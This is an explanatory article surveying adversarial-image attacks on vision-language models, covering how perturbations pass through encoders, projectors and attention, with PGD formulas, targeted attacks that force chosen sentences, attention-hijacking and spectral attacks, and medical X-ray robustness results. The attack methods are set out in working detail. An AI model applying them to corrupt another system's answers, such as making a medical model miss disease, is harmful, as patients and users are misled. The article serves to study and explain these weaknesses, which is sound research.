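# Adversarial images in vision-language models: how tampering with one input corrupts the answer

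## What is a vision-language model, and what does an attack on one input change?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and invoices, operate web pages and answer questions about medical scans. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a model answer wrongly, usually through changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker leaves the user's question unchanged, and the wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one.

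### One X-ray and one question

A user might give MedGemma 1.5, an open medical VLM from Google, a chest X-ray and ask, "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung). The model has the usual three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). A small network called a projector maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. The language model itself, called the language decoder, writes the answer.

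Software first rescales the X-ray to the encoder's input size, which is 896 × 896 pixels according to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The encoder, a network with 400 million weights, divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. It then refines the vectors layer by layer, using an operation called attention. For each patch, attention computes a score against every patch in the image, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds a mixture of the patches' vectors in those proportions to the patch's own vector. A vector that first described one corner of the lung ends up carrying information from the whole image, so changing a few pixels can alter the vectors for distant parts of the picture.

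The vectors that go on to the language model are the visual tokens. MedGemma 1.5 uses 21,760 of them for a scan of 85 slices, or 256 per image, and each therefore stands for an area of about 56 × 56 pixels. The projector has to bring them to the same length as word vectors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, a research model on which many later designs build, and gave it the simplest projector possible, a single matrix W:

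H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g the encoder, Z the encoder's output and H the visual tokens as the decoder receives them.

The question goes through fewer steps than the image. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, and the decoder looks up a stored vector for each. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) represents the decoder's input as [Hᵛ; Hᵗ], a single sequence with the visual tokens before the word tokens. With a ten-word question, MedGemma's 256 visual tokens make up more than nine-tenths of that sequence.

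From the sequence the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it and starts again. For LLaVA, the probability of a whole answer of L tokens is a product:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to L

The probability of each word in the answer depends on the image. An altered X-ray can change the first word from "Yes" to "No", and each later word then depends on both the altered image and that wrong first word.

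Developers often reuse an existing encoder. LLaVA uses the encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout training. Google also froze the encoder of MedGemma 1.5 while training the decoder further. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that a VLM inherits the weaknesses of a reused encoder, including its errors on images designed to fool plain classifiers. Reuse also means that an attacker can sometimes download the encoder even when the rest of the VLM is secret.

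### How the image reaches the language model

VLMs differ most in their fusion layers, which are the projector and the attention layers where text tokens attend to visual tokens. The design of these layers determines how much of the encoder's output reaches the decoder and at how many points it enters.

LLaVA and Alibaba's recent Qwen models use a projector with concatenation, the arrangement just described. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network and raised the input size to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder then produces a 24 × 24 grid of vectors (*Imp*, 2024), and all 576 go to the decoder. Qwen2.5-VL places its patch vectors in the decoder's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Its projector first merges each 2 × 2 block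 of vectors into one visual token, as does Qwen3-VL's (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Concatenation passes on almost everything the encoder produces, and every decoder layer can use it.

Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder, projects them separately and adds them to the intermediate vectors in the decoder's first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several versions of this technique, called DeepStack. Qwen's extra vectors describe the same patches at other stages of processing, while the original DeepStack adds new visual detail by feeding in crops at higher resolution. In Qwen3-VL, the same altered pixels therefore reach the decoder by several paths, but we can't tell from the architecture alone whether that makes the model easier to mislead.

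Llama 3.2 Vision, from Meta, keeps the visual tokens out of the text sequence. Its decoder has extra cross-attention layers, in which the text tokens supply the queries and the image supplies only the keys, which the queries are matched against, and the values, which the text tokens retrieve (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*). Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such layer after every fourth ordinary layer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) count 8 cross-attention layers among the 40 layers of the 11-billion-weight version in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*.

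The model receives 1,601 visual tokens for a small image and 6,404 for a large one, but Lee and colleagues found that the text tokens kept drawing on the same small group of them from layer to layer. When they discarded about 60% of the visual tokens after the first cross-attention layer, the model's score on SEED-Bench, a test of image understanding, fell only from 72.6 to 71.4. An alteration to the image would then affect the answer mainly through the tokens that the text draws on.

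Meta's engineers came across a related sensitivity when training became numerically unstable after they added the encoder. They thought the most likely cause was that image tokens enter through all the cross-attention layers, so small errors compound. These were rounding errors in training, so they are only a hint about adversarial images.

BLIP-2, an earlier model from Salesforce (Li, Li and colleagues, *BLIP-2*, 2023), has a small network between the encoder and decoder that acts as a bottleneck. The network has 32 learned query vectors, each of which uses attention to collect information from the encoder's output. The encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the bottleneck passes on 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, about 9% as many values. Another layer projects these vectors and places them before the question, so the last step is again concatenation. The first Qwen-VL (*Qwen-VL*,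 2023) worked in a similar way with 256 queries.

Li and colleagues trained the queries to extract whatever is most relevant to the accompanying text, so the 32 vectors may leave out a faint shadow that captions seldom mention. This compression does not protect against attacks, however, because the training contained no altered images and an attacker needs to change only the information in those vectors.

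### Perturbation, budget and success

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to an input image x to produce the adversarial image x + δ. The budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers usually give the budget as a fraction of that range. With ε = 8/255, a pixel with the grey value 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. A shift of 8 is about 3% of the full range and hard to see, but the attacker may alter all 802,816 pixels of MedGemma's input at once and choose whether to brighten or darken each one. Some studies instead limit the number of altered pixels or the overall size of the change.

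In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer and looks for the δ that makes the model's output differ as much as possible from the true one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer and looks for the δ that brings the output as close to it as possible. The two attacks are equivalent for a yes-or-no question about an effusion, because there is only one wrong answer. They differ when the model writes a full report. An untargeted attack then succeeds if the report contains any serious error, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it contains the error the attacker chose, such as a false finding of a collapsed left lung.

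To find δ, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps δ within the budget after each one. PGD requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. One way to attack such a model is transfer, in which the attacker makes the image using another model, the surrogate, and relies on it to work on the target too. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows one component, such as the encoder. Of the 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses they tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 assumed white-box access. Images or video were involved in 58 of the 65.

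The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed by a study's own criterion. For a classifier, the criterion is simple because the label is either right or wrong. For open text, researchers must also decide how to judge success, such as by requiring a target phrase in the answer or having a second model judge it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues instead compared the answers before and after the attack, using one score for similar meaning and another for shared word sequences. A correct paraphrase lowers the second score, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong. Success rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same criterion and the same starting set of images, since some researchers attack only images that the model first answered correctly.

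This definition excludes three other ways of corrupting a model's answers. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in the training data, which also affects later users. An attacker can also alter the model's weights, for example by hiding a trigger in a shared encoder, whereas an adversarial image leaves the model unchanged. Ordinary image noise from a scanner or file compression is excluded because, unlike an attacker's perturbation, it isn't designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Text-in-image attacks, which place readable words in the picture, are part of the subject but work differently.

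### From image classifiers to open answers

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, images with changes that people could barely see but that made a deep image classifier assign the wrong label. A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a still influential explanation, that networks behave locally much like weighted sums. If every input to a weighted sum moves by ε in the harmful direction, the total moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so tiny shifts across hundreds of thousands of pixels can produce a large one. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack and trained networks on the images it produced. Attacks on VLMs followed in 2023. According to Jain and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues manipulated the answers of several open models, and Dong and colleagues misled Google's Bard chatbot with images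 they had optimised on other vision encoders. Other work that year used images to bypass safety training, insert hidden instructions and trigger unwanted use of software tools.

These later aims were possible because a VLM outputs open-ended text. An attacker can only make a classifier return a different label from a fixed list, but may try to make a VLM produce any sentence, including a false finding with a plausible explanation.

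The second difference is that the untouched question still affects the answer. When Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 for the colour of a man's shirt in a photograph, it replied with a full sentence. When they added a request for a single word or phrase, it replied "Yellow" for the same photograph. So an attacker who does not know what the user will ask must find a perturbation that works across many questions.

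A model's answer can also depend more on the question than on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray. One medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered "Yes" every time. Three others (MedGemma 1.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL) changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, and changed 22% to 26% when it called for the same one. With a fixed noise image or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, these three said "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. An attacker might therefore cause a model to miss disease just by destroying the visual information, without aiming for a particular error.

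These results make any attack harder to interpret, because an answer that survives a perturbation may come from a robust model or from one that was not using the image. Only a control with swapped images can distinguish the two. But another patient's X-ray is a natural image that nobody optimised against the model, so a perturbation designed to change LLaVA-Med's constant "Yes" might still change it.

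## How is an image altered to mislead the model, and why not alter the words?

To alter an image, an attacker solves an optimisation problem. Among all the perturbations that the budget allows, the attacker looks for the one that does the most damage to the answer:

maximise J(x + δ, q) over δ, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

As before, x is the image, δ the perturbation and ε the budget, and q is the user's question. J is the objective, a number the attacker wants to raise. In an untargeted attack, J measures how improbable the true answer is. In a targeted attack, it measures how probable the chosen wrong answer is.

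### The PGD update

Nobody can try every permitted image. With a budget of 8/255, a mid-grey pixel value can take 17 levels. The 336 × 336 input of LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 values (three colours for each pixel), so the number of candidate images has more than 416,000 digits. PGD instead moves the image step by step in the direction that raises J:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇J(x + δₖ, q)), −ε, ε)

The index k counts the steps. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which J rises as each pixel value rises. Software computes all of these rates in one backward pass through the network, as it does in training, but an attack uses them to change the image instead of the weights. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, and α is the size of the step. The clip function, which is the "projection" in the method's name, cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. A second clip keeps every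 pixel between black and white.

With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can rise no higher than 128. If its gradient stays positive, it reaches 128 in four steps, passing through 122, 124 and 126. If changes to other pixels flip the gradient's sign along the way, the value comes back down.

### Why changes too small to see add up

A numerical example illustrates Goodfellow's weighted-sum explanation. Suppose a score s, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" as the first word of the answer, is a weighted sum of the 338,688 pixel values, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031.

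The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the small changes then push the score the same way:

338,688 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 10.6

If the model first gave "Yes" a probability of 99.9%, the score was about 6.9. It falls to −3.7, which gives "No" a probability of about 98%. A budget of just over 5/255 would have been enough to make the two words equally likely.

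Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√338,688 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.02

Both perturbations move every pixel value by exactly 8/255 and would be about equally hard for a person to see, but the aligned one shifts the score 582 times as far. In this linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so PGD would find the aligned perturbation without any search. In a real VLM, which is not linear, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to recompute it after every small step.

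### What the attacker optimises

The attacker can define J at different points in the model. The most direct choice is the probability of the output text. For a target answer t of L tokens,

J = Σ log p(tᵢ | x + δ, q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to L

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. This objective lets the attacker target exact words, but computing its gradient requires backpropagating through the decoder, the projector and the encoder, so the attacker needs the weights of all three and enough memory to run them. J also depends on the question, so to make one perturbation work for many questions, the attacker has to average J over all of them.

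Another choice is the distance between encoder features, which Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a second image, x*, and brings the encoder's output for the altered picture close to its output for x*:

J = −‖g(x + δ) − g(x*)‖²

The untargeted version pushes g(x + δ) away from g(x). It can't start from the original image, because the distance between the two is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Zini and colleagues therefore added a little random noise first. Neither version uses the question, and the encoders of their four test models held only 1.6% to 18% of the weights. The attacker chooses what the model should describe but doesn't control the wording, because the decoder still generates the sentence.

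The attacker can also target the fusion layers, using the vectors after the projector or after one of the decoder's attention layers. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that push these combined vectors towards those of a chosen concept, or away from those of the original input. This can differ from attacking the encoder because of the projector. In the first LLaVA, a change ΔZ in the encoder's output reaches the decoder as W · ΔZ, where the matrix W may shrink some directions and stretch others. An attack optimized on the encoder's output can use up its perturbation budget on changes that W then shrinks, while one optimized on the projector's output takes the shrinking into account. Deeper in the decoder, the vectors also depend on the question, so a perturbation optimized there fits that question better and others perhaps worse.

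Distance between features is only a proxy for a wrong answer. The decoder can produce the same word from two very different vectors, so an attacker who uses either feature objective has to check the model's output.

### Pixels and words

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in either direction and still have a valid pixel value, but words don't allow such small changes. Moving a token's stored vector slightly along the gradient gives a vector that matches no token, and rounding it to the nearest real token may undo the step or overshoot it. The attacker then has to search among word substitutions, and there are far fewer of these than possible changes to an image. A ten-word question with 20 alternatives for each word has about 17 trillion versions.

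The number of free choices also matters within images. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* compared attacks that could change colours freely with attacks that could change only brightness, and the colour attacks were consistently more effective. Likewise, in the linear example, the total shift drops by half, from 10.6 to about 5.3, if each pixel's three colour weights have independent random signs and the attacker must move all three values together.

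Attackers can also use gradients to alter text. Zini and colleagues recall that Andy Zou and colleagues used them in 2023 to find strings of tokens that defeat a language model's safety training when added to a request. But anyone who opens the log of inputs can see a strange suffix or a swapped word, while a change of 8/255 in an X-ray is invisible or looks like a compression artefact. The attacker also often has no access to the question, but may still be able to reach the image, since a photograph on a web page or a scan from another clinic may pass through many hands before a user asks about it.

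### Steering the answer word by word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, used this difference between pixels and words to attack every token of the answer. They first tested replacing words in the prompt with synonyms and adding random noise to the image, and found that the noise changed the model's output probabilities more. In the decoder's attention layers, image and text vectors interact in the same way, so a continuous shift in the visual tokens can affect every word that follows.

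Ordinary PGD was not enough to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence. Wang and colleagues blame the long chain of conditional probabilities, which leaves the attack stuck at local peaks, and the clipping, which interrupts the gradient. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack smooths the steps with running averages of past gradients and replaces the clipping with an S-shaped function whose output always lies within the budget. On the open model Phi-3, these changes together raised the attack's success rate from 71% to 96% and cut the average number of steps from 104 to 26.

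The main test combined 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target sentences on four open models, with full access to their weights. GPT-4o judged whether the output matched the target. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and between 78% and 100% of the time for each pairing of model and prompt. When asked to describe a picture, the models could be made to reply with the name of the conference where the paper appeared.

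The same method can also produce less obvious errors. Wang and colleagues asked each model whether a plainly visible object was present in each of 518 photographs. The models wrongly answered "no" for 0.3% to 6.7% of the unaltered photographs, and for at least 99% after a perturbation of 4/255. One image with a perturbation of 16/255 made LLaVA name Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web under two wordings of the question, even though the question could be answered without an image.

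Some of the other success rates need to be compared with a baseline. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model write a caption when the user had asked for a category. GPT-4o counted 81% of Phi-3's answers to unaltered images as failures of this kind, so the attack raised the rate by only 17 percentage points, to 98%. The attack also transfers poorly between architectures and becomes harder as the target sentence gets longer. The results are strong evidence about models whose weights the attacker has, but much weaker evidence about closed models.

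Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that images are the more sensitive input. The full version is in the preprint of *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025). It compares certified radii, where a certified radius is a size of perturbation that provably cannot change the next token, provided that the model's answer is averaged over random noise. If p₁ and p₂ are bounds on the probabilities of the likeliest token and its nearest rival under that noise, the radii are:

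image: (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

text: the larger of (1/2ω) · log(p₁/p₂) and −(1/ω) · log(1 − p₁ + p₂)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and σ and ω set the scale of the noise for images and for text. With σ = ω = 1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the text radius (1.61) is larger than the image radius (1.28), as the proof requires. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which the proof also allows, the text radius (0.22) is smaller than the image radius (0.25). So the result depends on the noise scales and the model's probabilities. Pixel distances and word-vector distances also have no common unit. The experiments support the claim better than the proof does.

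### Small edits to the question

Other edits to a question can do more than swapping in synonyms. In *When Minor Edits Matter*, Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) left ultrasound images untouched and had a language model rewrite the accompanying questions. The rewrites imitated hurried clinicians' writing, with typos, shorthand, vague requests and ambiguous wording. These small variations could meaningfully shift the answers of leading medical VLMs on multiple-choice questions about the scans. Such edits require no gradients, and someone reading the log would see an ordinary message. However, an ambiguous edit can change the right answer, so some of these failures may be due to the question rather than the model.

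Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) controlled for this in *PSF-Med*, using chest X-rays. They paired 26,850 questions with 92,856 paraphrases and kept a paraphrase only if a judge model classified it as having the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. A second judge model from another developer gave the same classification for 91.6% of 500 sampled pairs. Across nine VLMs, the share of paraphrases that reversed the answer ranged from 3% for a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to 37% for RadFM. It was about 12% for MedGemma 1.5.

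Synonyms such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax" had the least effect, reversing the answer in 6% to 8% of cases. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" reversed it in 25% to 35%. This matters because Wang and colleagues compared image noise with synonym swaps, the kind of text edit that disturbs these models least. The paraphrases in PSF-Med were also not chosen to do harm, whereas an attacker could try several and keep the one that worked.

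A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still be a poor one. MedGemma-27B reversed only 9.4% of its answers to reworded questions about whether a finding was present, but 85% of its answers stayed the same when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray. The figures for the smaller MedGemma-4B were 18.2% and 66.4%. The larger model's consistency may come partly from ignoring the image, the same problem Lotfinia and colleagues found by swapping X-rays between patients.

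Prompts can also contain false information. According to *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* (2026), medical VLMs tend to follow what the user writes whether or not it is accurate.

### Altering both inputs

If each input has its own weakness, an attacker who controls both should do better than one who controls only one. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* with a method called Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy. It searches for one image perturbation and one text perturbation that work across many images and prompts, updating the two together. The target answer was "I am sorry", and they scored how close the model's output came to that phrase in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match, so the scores are not success rates.

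On LLaVA, with pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3, the results were as follows:

| What the attacker changed | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.424 |
| Text only | 0.681 |
| Image only | 0.693 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.793 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.872 |

Altering the image alone or the words alone gives about the same result, and altering both gives a clearly stronger one. Most of the gain comes from general questions about the picture, where the image perturbation alone scored 0.438, no better than the 0.472 for untouched inputs, while the joint attack scored 0.854. But two rival methods that altered only the image scored 0.79 and 0.82 overall on the same model and pictures. The joint attack's overall score was only 0.05 higher than the better of these.

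Altering the text also faces a practical obstacle. Fang and colleagues add the text perturbation to the prompt's vectors, but a user of an ordinary chat window or programming interface can send only words. This half of the attack therefore needs more access than the "black-box" label suggests. A term in the objective is meant to align the gradients of the two perturbations, but the attack as printed minimises the square of their product, which would push that product towards zero. Joint optimisation helped in the test, though perhaps not for the reason given.

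*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) compares altering images with altering text, using real words and no gradients. Its program, MoST, combines everyday image damage such as blur, fog and compression with text damage such as typos, sound-alike words and irrelevant additions. It keeps the combinations that do the most harm with the least change, then varies them again. The model's task was to draw a box around a named object. A run counted as a success if the model returned no box, or if the overlap between its box and the correct one fell from at least 0.5 to below 0.25, where 1 is a perfect fit.

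For pictures with a single object, Qwen3-VL failed in 5% of the runs that changed only the image, 94% of those that changed only the text and 90% of those that changed both. The image changes could be fairly large, as the search could stop at an average change of up to a tenth of the pixel range, about three times a budget of 8/255. InternVL3.5 failed in 78%, 88% and 97% of the same three kinds of run, respectively, but only 32 of its 100 images met the starting condition, and the differences were not statistically significant. Changing only the image was not significantly the most effective method for any of the four models on any type of scene.

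Changing both inputs seldom produced more failures than changing the text alone, but it did allow smaller text edits, and the reduction was significant in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene. The changes were still far from invisible, since human participants found the altered inputs clear enough to do the task in only 60% to 76% of assessments. Some text edits also damaged the object's name, and a model that can't identify its target from the text will fail however good its vision is.

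The results of Wang and colleagues and of Weissl and colleagues are compatible, because the two groups gave the attacker different tools. Blur and fog are closer to the coin tosses in the linear example than to the aligned changes, so most of their effect cancels out. The image is more vulnerable than the text when the attacker can compute or estimate gradients on the target model or a similar surrogate. It is also the better choice for an attacker who wants particular words in the answer or expects someone to read the question. Without gradients, the text is often more vulnerable, at least for Qwen3-VL and in the medical tests, because a short search can find a few ordinary-looking edits that change the answer. In a clinic, a doctor typing in a hurry may make such edits by accident.

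## How does the change pass through the fusion layers to the answer?

A perturbation reaches the answer in stages. The altered pixels change the encoder's vectors, and the projector turns these into altered visual tokens. Attention spreads the change to the question's tokens, and the decoder computes the next word from the last vector in the sequence. At every stage, the model's weights can amplify or reduce the change.

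### From pixels to visual tokens

For a small perturbation, the change in the encoder's output is roughly a matrix times the perturbation:

ΔZ = g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ G · δ

Each entry of G is the rate at which one number in the output changes with one pixel value. As in the earlier linear example, the effects of the individual pixel changes in a random δ mostly cancel in this product, while those in an optimised δ add up.

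With the single-matrix projector of the first LLaVA, the next step is exact:

ΔH = W · ΔZ

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. A change becomes ten times as long in a direction with a singular value of 10, and practically disappears in a direction with a singular value of 0.001. LLaVA-1.5's projector has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so how much it stretches a change also depends on the image.

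### How unaltered words take in the change

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) points out that attention is the only operation inside the decoder that moves information between positions. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In a model that places the image before the question, every word of the question can therefore receive information from the altered image, while the visual tokens receive none from the question.

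For one text token, attention works as follows:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₘ), summed over all tokens m

a = Σ αⱼ vⱼ, summed over all tokens j

Here q is the text token's query, of length d, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value computed from token j. The score s measures how well the query and key match, α is the resulting weight, and a is the mixture that the layer adds to the text token's vector.

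Suppose there are only four visual tokens, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The attacker alters the fourth patch so that its key matches the query better, and its score rises to 3:

| Visual token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 53% | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 8% |
| 4 (altered) | 0 | 7% | 3 | 61% |

The word "effusion" in the question is unchanged, but it now draws mostly on the altered patch. To see the effect on the answer, suppose each value is a single number, +1 for evidence of fluid and −1 for evidence against it. If the first three patches hold +1 and the fourth holds −1, the mixture falls from +0.86 to −0.22. An attacker who left the scores alone and changed only the fourth patch's value would have to lower it from −1 to about −16 for the same result, because the patch's weight would still be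 7%.

In general, a perturbation acts through both the values and the weights:

Δa = Σ αⱼ Δvⱼ + Σ Δαⱼ (vⱼ + Δvⱼ)

Tokens compete for attention weight, which dampens the second effect. If the other 255 of MedGemma's 256 visual tokens all have a score of 1, raising one patch's score from 0 to 3 gives it only 2.8% of the weight, and it would need a score of about 7 to reach 61%. But an attacker who can change every pixel can raise some scores while lowering others. Some attacks on medical scans do this to shift the model's attention to the background.

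Zhang and colleagues traced how visual information normally moves through four LLaVA models. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the lower layers, the question's tokens took in general information about the whole image. In the middle layers, they took in details of the objects the question was about. The combined information then moved to the last position, where the decoder predicts the answer. *V-SEAM* (2025) also points to the middle of the decoder, placing the matching of image and text in layers 8 to 16 of LLaVA and InstructBLIP and the formation of the answer in the layers after that.

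The question's tokens are an important store of visual information. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model whose answer tokens could not attend to the image still described it with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.4 out of 1. When the question's tokens could not attend to the image, the description failed completely. These experiments used unaltered images, so they establish that visual information reaches the answer through the question's tokens, but they don't show how an attack exploits this route.

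In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined attention while PGD was running. Each layer performs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. In a few heads in the middle layers of InternVL-2.5, the answer tokens gradually attended more to the image and less to the question, while most other heads hardly changed. When they paired the finished image with a new question, the attack worked where this shift persisted and failed where it broke down.

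They then made the shift part of the objective by adding a penalty whenever the average attention to a visual token fell below 1.5 times the average attention to a text token. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer matched the target character for character. On questions unrelated to the image, the success rate against InternVL-2.5 was 3.5% for plain PGD, 0.1% for the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack from the previous section, and 95.7% for the new attack.

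In a separate test, removing only the attention penalty cut the attack's success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%, but success on the original question stayed at 100%. An attacker who knows the question therefore doesn't need to force attention onto the image to corrupt the answer, but forcing attention matters when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

### From the residual stream to the next word

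Each decoder layer adds its results to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and Zhang and colleagues write it as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where l is the layer, a is the output of attention and f is the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The change caused by the attack follows the same rule:

Δhˡ = Δhˡ⁻¹ + Δaˡ + Δfˡ

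A change that has entered the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Small effects per layer can also compound. If each of 28 layers added 5% to the change in the same direction, it would end up 3.9 times as large, and if each removed 5%, only 24% would remain. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues found in *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) that the decoder of Qwen2.5-VL amplifies the change for some images and suppresses it for others. An attacker can also choose the direction of the change. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), an innocuous-looking frame around the picture pushes the stream along directions linked to particular behaviours.

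After the last layer, the decoder multiplies the final vector h by a matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(E · h)

The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" therefore change by

(e_Yes − e_No) · Δh

where e_Yes and e_No are the rows for the two words. Only the part of Δh that lies along the difference between these rows affects the choice between them. A large change in another direction leaves that choice alone, and a small one in this direction can reverse it.

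The outcome also depends on how confident the model was. If the log-odds of "Yes" start at 0.5, a shift of −1 lowers its probability from 62% to 38% and changes the answer. If they start at 6.9, the same shift lowers it only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports the change at both ends of this path for 500 pairs of images in which the attack had reversed the answer. On average, the vectors of the projected visual tokens changed by 5.7% of their length, and those of the text tokens deep in the decoder changed by 2.6%. This smaller relative change still reversed the answer. The drop from 5.7% to 2.6% isn't a pure measure of how much of the change was lost, because the text vectors also contain the question and the model's general knowledge of language, which the attack did not touch.

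### Content lost in near-null directions

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues propose that shrinking, which has so far worked against the attacker, can also help the attacker if the layer shrinks the image's true content. A weight matrix nearly erases whatever lies along the singular directions with the smallest singular values. They argue that attacks push the model's vectors into these directions, so that the description of the image fades as it passes through the network.

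An attack can weaken the output by adding a component that the matrix erases, because most decoder layers first rescale each vector to a standard length. The added component makes the vector longer, so rescaling leaves the rest of it smaller. Without rescaling, the rest would produce the same output as before. For example, take a vector of length 3 in a direction with a singular value of 10. Rescaled to length 1, it produces an output of length 10. If the attack adds a component of length 4 in a near-null direction, the total length becomes 5, the useful part is 3/5 after rescaling, and the output drops to 6.

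Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measure how much of the vectors lies in the bottom directions b₁ … bₛ:

Ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (bⱼ · hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖)², for tokens i = 1 to N and directions j = 1 to s

Ψ runs from 0, when the vectors have no component in these directions, to 1, when they lie entirely within them. The spectral attack optimizes a perturbation to raise Ψ in selected layers. It can combine this with an older objective, which makes the vectors in every encoder and decoder block as unlike the originals as possible. On Qwen2.5-VL, tuning reduced the older objective's weight to zero.

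The tests covered Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, with 100 photographs for each combination of attack and budget. The question was always "What is shown in the image?" The budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.005 of the pixel range, or about 0.5 to 1.3 grey levels out of 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the picture would distort many of these changes.

The table gives the score for word sequences shared with the original answer at the largest budget. A lower score means a stronger attack. The last column gives the share of non-attention weight matrices whose smallest singular value is below 0.001.

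| Model | Best of six rival attacks | Spectral attack | Matrices with a near-null direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.199 | 0.010 | 24.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.291 | 0.236 | 27.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.228 | 0.221 | 12.2% |

The attack's score was lower than the best rival's by 95% on Qwen2.5-VL, 19% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3% on Gemma 3. On the score for similarity in meaning, the largest gains were 20%, 7% and under 1%, respectively, and one rival did slightly better on Gemma 3 at this budget. Under the attack, Qwen2.5-VL gave a meaningless description of a coastal scene, and LLaVA-1.5 described an ambulance as a car crash.

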